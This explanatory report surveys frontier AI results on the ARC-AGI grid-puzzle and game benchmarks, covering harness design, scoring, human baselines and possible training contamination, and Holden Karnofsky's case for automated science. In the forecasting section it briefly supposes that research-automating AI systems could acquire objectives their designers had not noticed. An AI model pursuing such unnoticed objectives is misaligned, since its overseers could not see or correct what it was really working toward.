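# Frontier AI Failures in Unfamiliar Environments and Everyday Computer and Business Tasks, 2024–2026

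## What the failures are and why they matter for automated science

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From 2024 onward, researchers kept finding that such models could pass graduate science exams but still failed at tasks people can do without training. Six tasks drew most of the attention: solving grid puzzles (the tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2), playing games that come without instructions (ARC-AGI-3), doing everyday work on a computer (OSWorld), playing the long video game Pokémon, learning the card game Earthborne Rangers by practice, and running a small shop (Vending-Bench and Project Vend).

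AI systems have since overcome several of these failures. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that builds these tests. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March 2026. By early September it was 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Any claim that AI cannot do one of these things should therefore be dated. The scores do not settle whether the failures had a common cause, or whether AI systems could do most of the work of science while that cause remains.

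### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text, and usually images, and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes software that shows the model the state of an environment, extracts the intended action from the model's reply, and carries it out. After each action, the software shows the model the result so that the model can choose the next one.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies observations, memory and tools such as a web browser, and carries out the model's actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts published in February 2026, calls much the same thing "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

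This matters most for memory. For each reply, a model has only the text the harness gives it, and it can take in only so much at once, so someone has to decide what to drop. That decision can have a large effect, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and cut off the oldest part of the record of play once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the earlier play instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

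Novel environments are the hardest cases for an agent. Their rules and goals did not appear in the model's training, so the agent must work them out by acting. Agents also need to learn from experience, which means getting better at a task by repeating it after training has ended. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so what an agent learns usually has to be saved in notes or history that the harness keeps.

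### How a benchmark produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the code, model or person that scores it a grader. Good graders check the outcome rather than the agent's account of it. If an agent reports that it booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether a reservation exists in the database.

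Models behave differently from run to run, so testers usually run several trials, and the reported score depends on how they combine the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. For long tasks, testers can report a partial score, which is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passes, or full completion, which is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. An agent that passes nine out of ten checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 90% and a full completion rate of zero.

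Some tests also measure action efficiency, which compares how many actions an agent and a person take to finish a level. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that takes 100 actions where the human reference took 10 earns 1% for that level. An agent can therefore score very low on a level it finished if it took many more actions than the human reference.

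The human baseline, meaning people's measured performance on the same test, needs the same scrutiny because it depends on who was tested and how the testers counted their results. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Both statements hold. The foundation also had to revise its baseline, which first compared models with the second-best human on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* conceded that lucky early guesses had affected this comparison, which was meant to measure reasoning.

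Test builders keep some items unpublished. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Semi-private items are unpublished but are shown to outside models during testing. Those models run on their developers' servers, so testing sends the items there, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the preceding test, acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage.

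Leakage matters because it can cause contamination, which is when a model's training data contains test items or material close to them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems taken from public code. Material close to the test items can also enter the training data without a leak. A developer can have a model generate huge numbers of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, until little in the real test is new.

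Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that top scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error of that gap. The index is 1 if the top five models tie and falls to about 0.02 if the gap is twice the error. When scores cluster well below the maximum, they call it stagnation instead. Scores clustered near zero are one example, and a new kind of model may quickly spread them out.

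### High scores beside simple failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that by late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate exams in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on a graduate-level science test. The same chapter describes how a pop-up advertisement on a website could disrupt an agent's entire task.

Two results from the summer of 2025, both now dated, show the sharp contrast between AI performance on hard mathematics and on an everyday task. In July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. It earned 35 of 42 points, working in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5 hours. In September, Alek Safar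 gave 11 models and five people ClockBench, a test with 720 questions about 180 specially drawn analog clocks. The Decoder reported in *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* that people answered 89.1% correctly and the best model 13.3%. Five people provide only a rough human baseline, but the gap is wide enough that a more precise one would not change the conclusion. By April 2026, the best model in Stanford University's AI Index scored 50.6%, against 90.1% for people, as Agarwal (2026) noted in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*.

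Expert performance on some tasks beside weak performance on others that people find easier is an uneven capability profile. Most writers call it jaggedness. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, wrote in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, of a "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and too unreliable in others to use without human expertise. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition; most versions involve matching people across most intellectual work.)

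Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found in November that simple errors were no longer the main problem. When asked to rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website, Claude Fable 5.2 first produced an accurate but joyless site, then a children's game with bells to ring. Each fault took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the model had detected none of them on its own. Mollick also doubted that the model could run a business independently yet; he had stopped that experiment before the business opened.

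### Three explanations of a low score

When a model fails at something easy, the test or the harness may be at fault. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores zero over many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task. A score that jumps when someone repairs the test or the harness without changing the model would support this explanation.

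However, a harness can also supply its designer's solution. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses based on three of its public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a handcrafted strategy had worked where it happened to fit. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, would exclude any harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark's format but allow general settings that every customer can use, The Decoder reported. This rule seems reasonable, and both settings in OpenAI's experiment would be allowed under it.

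A low score may instead come from a single untrained skill, as seems to be the case with clock reading. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* describes a study in which models got the positions of the hands right less than a quarter of the time at best. Removing the second hand did not help, so the researchers suspected that the models had trouble detecting hands and interpreting angles. The evidence would favour this explanation if the failure could be traced to a specific skill, training that skill fixed it, and the same model could handle other unfamiliar tasks that do not need the skill.

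The remaining explanation is a generality gap, a general weakness at new kinds of task rather than a set of separate weaknesses that developers can train away one by one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues for something close to this. It says that models reason well where their training covered the domain and answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. It also objects to the word "jagged", arguing that the unevenness merely reflects what developers have trained. If a generality gap exists, scores should fall as tasks become less familiar, whatever the tasks are about. Training should raise scores on one test, but models should score near the bottom again on the next new kind of test. It would be strong evidence against a generality gap if a model scored high on its first attempt at many unrelated kinds of task that nobody had prepared it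 for.

When models pass a test they failed a few months earlier, it is hard to tell whether the failure came from an untrained skill or a gap in general ability, because developers work on whatever test attracts attention. The next unfamiliar test is more informative, provided the model has had no special preparation for it. A single success is only weak evidence of general ability. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, a job for which there seemed to be no public instructions, and it wrote six games on the first try. But the job was programming, where developers have concentrated their training.

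More than one of these explanations can be true at once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because of its harness. With the harness repaired, it still scored 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

### Why forecasters watch for automated science

Automated science means AI systems doing most of the work of research, from choosing questions to checking results. Its place in forecasting owes much to *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, an August 2021 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Because that is hard to picture, the post described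 one kind of AI that would be enough, called a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. This is any system, or collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Karnofsky argued that the number of human minds limits the pace of research, and that number grows only as fast as the population. Computers already help, but people still have to do part of the work. PASTA systems would remove this limit because they could copy themselves and run at different speeds. Some of their ideas would be ways to make more and better PASTA systems, which would then have more ideas. Karnofsky thought this loop could produce explosive growth in science and technology. He thought it could also create serious danger, since such systems might acquire objectives that their designers had not noticed.

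PASTA also offered a way around the dispute over AGI, because Karnofsky thought "something narrower" would be enough. His post sketches how developers might build it, with separate systems that write papers, critique designs and judge originality, and manager systems that allocate the work. But the sketch also has AI systems acquiring generic human abilities, such as learning a science from textbooks with few examples. A generality gap would affect those abilities, so the proposal leaves open how narrow PASTA could be.

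In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky later named full automation as the weakest point of the argument. Karnofsky acknowledged that if AI did 99% of what research requires, for instance proposing experiments without being able to run them, the last 1% might hold back everything else, but replied that full automation might be necessary only in a few areas, such as computers, solar panels and manufacturing robots.

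There are two positions on the generality gap. One, the bypass view, is that AI systems can automate science while the gap remains, because research consists largely of tasks for which developers can train models or build harnesses, and doing those tasks well would be enough.

According to the crossing view, AI systems cannot automate science until the gap has closed. Research keeps leading to situations that nobody has prepared a model for. If a system failed in them, people would still have to do the work that limits how fast research moves.

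## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles built to resist memorization

ARC-AGI-1 grew out of Chollet's objection, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), to measuring intelligence by comparing machines with people at single tasks such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A program can play as well because its developers wrote in what they knew about the game, or gave it far more practice than any person could have. Chollet called this "buying" skill, and attributed any intelligence a chess program displays to its programmers.

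Chollet proposed instead to define a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. High skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because enough practice can produce it.

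### Core knowledge and a worked puzzle

A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs tasks that assume the same starting knowledge in both. Chollet drew this knowledge from developmental psychology, where the theory of core knowledge holds that humans are born with a few basic assumptions, such as that objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact, and that some objects are agents that pursue goals. The theory also holds that people can count, compare and add small quantities, and that they have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. The ARC puzzles are meant to require only this knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled what counts as core knowledge.

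Chollet also wanted to control for experience, with "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance". So part of the original set of 1,000 puzzles was hidden, and people designed most of the puzzles by hand. Chollet thought generating them with a program would be a weakness, because anyone who worked out how the program operated could solve everything it produced.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gives a small example with three-by-three grids, where each input row contains one grey cell. In one pair, the grey cells are on the right, in the middle and on the left, from top to bottom, and the output rows are solid green, yellow and red. The position of the grey cell sets the colour of the whole row: red for left, yellow for middle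 and green for right. The test input has grey cells on the right, on the left and in the middle, so the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

The solver must build the complete output grid, including its size, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer incorrect. ARC Prize allows two attempts, partly because a few examples can fit more than one rule. A language model usually receives the grids as digits, with one digit for each colour. In the first pair, the top row of the input is 0, 0, 5, and its output is 3, 3, 3.

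### From 0% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1

The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Together, that year's entries solved 49%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that nearly half the hidden puzzles might be solvable with computing power and little abstract reasoning.

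Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between those years, so scaling alone did little to raise scores.

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The costs of these runs are estimates, because the preview was not the version that OpenAI later sold. ARC Prize now puts them at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while Chollet and colleagues gave $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was weaker, scoring 41% at its low reasoning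 setting and 53% at medium.

In Chollet's view, earlier language models store many small routines and fetch the one a prompt calls for, so they fail when a problem needs a routine they don't have. He speculated that o3 could assemble a new routine by searching through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which looked promising, but OpenAI had not published the method. He called the result a breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also expected it to score under 30% on the next version of the test.

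### What made ARC-AGI-2 harder

That forecast was optimistic. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4% at its cheaper setting. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0%. The released o3 scored 3%, and Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids and example pairs. ARC Prize removed the puzzles that brute-force search had solved in 2020 and added larger grids with more objects. The main change was that most puzzles now combined several ideas. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up, so the solver must work through every step in order. In a third, the solver has to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and a colour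 cue determines which side.

Some puzzles also define their own symbols. In one, a key shows coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and each shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. ARC Prize found that reasoning models tried symmetry and mirroring on such puzzles but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything. The same models could reliably find and apply a single rule that covered the whole grid.

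To set a human baseline for ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public, who solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, typically in a little over two minutes. Experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles did not clearly predict who did well. ARC Prize lists human performance as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but its panel averaged 60%, which is a better guide to what an ordinary person would score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* adds that solving a puzzle could mean getting only one of its test grids right, and that its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the semi-private set.

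### How the scores rose

As of December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model, 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) attributed much of the year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the errors to improve it.

The puzzles suit this method because a system can check candidate rules against the examples. It can write a rule as a short computer program, run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs. If any result is wrong, the system revises the program and tries again. One competitor, Eric Pang, evolved Python programs this way and saved useful pieces for later puzzles. Another, Jeremy Berman, evolved instructions in English. The system then applies the surviving program or instructions to the test grid, although a rule that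 fits every example can still be wrong.

A company called Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro the same month, without an outside loop.

Long reasoning can achieve some of the same effect inside the model. The model tests an idea against the examples and backtracks if it conflicts with one. This can use a lot of text for little benefit. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while the longer-thinking version, Deep Think, used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. ARC Prize expected developers to build general refinement methods into their models.

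The remaining gap nearly closed during 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI's announcement. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 97.5% and 92.5%. The highest ARC-AGI-2 score in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 in November. Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two tests no longer separate the leading models.

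### Did the laboratories train on similar puzzles?

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for. ARC Prize now believes that the laboratories' models did practise for it, whether or not anyone intended that. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that models were repeatedly trained on their own correct solutions to generated puzzles, of which there may have been millions.

Training on generated puzzles helps. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle, by training a small model on synthetic puzzles and then training it further during the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it reported the result.

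The most direct evidence that a frontier model saw ARC puzzles in training comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the ARC colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. That seems right, but the colour code is public and knowing it does not solve a puzzle, so this evidence does not show how much the training material raised the model's score.

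Another clue is that many models score lower on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, according to a Poetiq analysis reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The o3 preview scored 91.5% on public puzzles and 87.5% on semi-private ones at its expensive setting, but ARC-AGI-1's public and semi-private sets were not matched for difficulty, so the four-point gap is weak evidence. A similar gap on ARC-AGI-2 would be stronger evidence because ARC Prize used human results to match its sets.

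There is no evidence that laboratories obtained the hidden puzzles themselves. Some AI companies donate to ARC Prize, but ARC Prize says that sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden puzzles, and it has recruited an academic panel to audit its testing.

ARC Prize concedes that practice probably raised the scores by an unknown amount. It still maintains that reasoning models made real progress, because they can handle puzzles further from their training data than earlier models could. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that the newest language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If memorizing puzzles were enough, those models should have done well too. This is a good argument that simple memorization doesn't explain the scores, but it is weaker against the practice loop, which trains a model on chains of reasoning and would mainly help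 models that reason.

New puzzles are a better check. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 by hand and gave them to five models from before GPT-6, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether other input-output pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models passed all five of these additional tasks on only 1% to 8% of the new puzzles. Even on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, where the three proprietary models gave the right output 84% to 89% of the time, no model passed all five on more than 58%.

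These figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because one mistake in any of the five exercises fails the puzzle, most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and nobody measured how ordinary people would do. Stronger evidence comes from cases where a model wrote a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test but then got one of the other exercises wrong. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the wrong answer matched the output of the model's own program only 21% of the time. So in most of these cases, the model had stated a rule that worked and then failed to follow it, rather than misunderstanding the rule in a consistent way.

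### Rapid saturation and generality

The scores show that a system built on a language model can work out a puzzle's rule from a few examples, which many people could reasonably doubt in early 2024. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a model that solves 95% of them is not simply retrieving stored answers. Practice may have made the kinds of rule familiar, but the model still has to find the right one for each puzzle.

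These scores are much weaker evidence of general intelligence, which Chollet defines by how much experience a system needs to learn new skills. If a developer trained a model on a million similar puzzles, its score reflects skill gained through practice. The laboratories have not published how much experience their models needed.

The most informative results may be the first ones on ARC-AGI-2, before developers could prepare for it. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, while ARC Prize's reported averages for its human panels fell only from 64.2% to 60%. The human comparison is rough, because the two averages come from different sets of puzzles and the testing may not have been equally careful. Even so, harder puzzles are unlikely to explain the whole drop. A generality gap would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of particular skills, such as reading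 symbols and combining rules, which developers could then train. Scores recovered to above 90% by July 2026, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but by then the laboratories had known the format for years.

It is also unclear how much skill at these puzzles matters for other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* objects that the benchmark may measure skill at one kind of abstraction puzzle. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else. He compared his hopes for the test to those the AI pioneer Allen Newell had for chess in 1973. Newell's hopes were largely disappointed, because chess programs improved without becoming more capable in general.

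ARC Prize concluded from the practice problem that hidden test items should differ in kind from any public ones. It had also decided to drop the grid puzzle format, and its next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions.

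## ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

The games in ARC-AGI-3 keep the coloured grids of the earlier tests but drop the worked examples. A player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys to press and may be able to undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The picture changes only in response to a move, so quick reflexes don't help. Language models receive the picture as text. At launch, the instructions told them only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to submit a move.

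Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes gets through it, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. In the game ar25, for instance, the first level has objects that move as mirror images of each other, and the second lets the player move the axis of the mirror. (ARC Prize publishes only these four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.)

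*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. The first, exploration, means pressing keys to find out what they do. Modelling is turning those observations into rules that predict the effect of the next move. Goal-setting is working out what a finished level would look like. Planning and execution means finding a sequence of moves that gets there and correcting it when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles tested modelling but not goal-setting, because the solver always knew the task was to produce an output grid.

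ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make the games. Like the grid puzzles, the games draw only on core knowledge, so green, for instance, does not mean "go". The designers also checked that each game was new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The 25 public games demonstrate the format. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games and keeps the fully private ones for its competition. To make practice less useful, it gave the hidden games many mechanics that do not appear in the public ones.

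### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a game is 20 actions and the agent takes 25. The ratio is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, so the agent scores 64% on that level. If it had taken 18 actions, the square would have been 1.23, which the cap reduces to 1.15. (The equation printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum.) Only moves in the game count as actions, and the agent can think for any length of time between them.

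The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Unfinished levels count as zero. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matched the baseline on the first three levels, earned 64% on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) / 21, or about 41%. An agent that finishes only four of the six levels can score at most 10/21, or about 48%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

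This formula pushes weak results towards zero. An agent that finished two levels out of six, using twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 3.6%. With equal weights and no squaring, it would score about 17%. *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the test is therefore informative mainly when a model is already close to human performance. The criticism is fair, and it means a jump from 1% to 30% can look more sudden than the underlying improvement. ARC Prize squared the ratio to avoid giving half marks to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person.

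### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize recruited between 450 and 500 members of the public (its publications give different totals) and tested them at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person got one attempt at a game, with a 30-minute limit. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished every level, and revised or dropped the others.

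The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true by construction, so it is weak evidence of how well an individual does. In the results ARC Prize has published for the public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

The human baseline is also higher than an average person's performance. ARC Prize sets it for each level at the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level, leaving out those who got stuck. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as a typical successful player, and few of the testers could have done that. OpenAI put the average tester at 48% on the public games, and momom2 estimated 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs. A score around 50% is a more sensible mark than 100% for judging whether a model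 has caught up with ordinary people.

### Scores below 1%

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the four frontier models it had tested all scored far below that mark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Much simpler software had done better in a preview competition the previous summer. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Its approach was essentially to try many actions and win by chance. The preview used different games, so the scores are not directly comparable, but their reasoning was clearly not helping the language models much.

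The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff had coding agents compare 160 recorded games, including the models' reasoning, with a written strategy for each game, and then checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common ways the models failed.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not turn this into a rule for playing the game. In the game cd82, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated the bucket and another dipped it, but it never connected the two observations and scored 0%.

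Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. They named Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others, then used their moves to test rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout.

In other cases a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept clicking on targets to try to fill them and never recovered.

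Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus 4.7 to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of GPT-5.5's wandering may have come from the official harness, which OpenAI later criticized for deleting private reasoning and limiting the record of play to 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most about 42 pictures. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every turn and could easily keep coming up with different answers. This explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which held on to a wrong theory for too long.

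Claude Opus 4.8 raised the record to only 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The model completed three levels of the game dc22, then used about 490 actions on the fourth while cycling through five theories that contradicted each other.

### The rise during the summer of 2026

Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9 and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reported that the runs cost $25,100 and $20,700, respectively. Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before. It also translated games into algebra, writing equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

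Opus 5 was also among the first models that a laboratory could have trained with the new test in mind, since its training data ran to May 2026, two months after the launch. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the gain with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 and roughly tied with two other models. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

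Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the poor result might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Two games are too few to settle the matter. But a model that knows the rules before its first move is recognizing a type of game rather than exploring a new one, so practice on similar games probably accounts for part of the gain.

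GPT-6 Astra followed on September 2. ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, this means that its hidden reasoning carries over from one move to the next and that the harness summarizes long histories. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

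| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| none | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so differences of about a point in the right-hand column are probably noise. The best run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per game attempted for a human tester, before bonuses.

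Astra also used actions more efficiently than people. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that the best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. The comparison favours the model in one way, because people had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and no paper, while Astra could write out unlimited reasoning without using up an action.

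Unlike the spring models, which produced confused theories, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. It recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. In s5i5, a game with coloured parts that the player can lengthen and shorten, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colour numbers. Other notes matched each control to its coordinates on the screen. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, to handle combat and moving patrols, and to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Opus 4.7 missed this step in cd82, where it had seen what each key did but never built a working model of the game.

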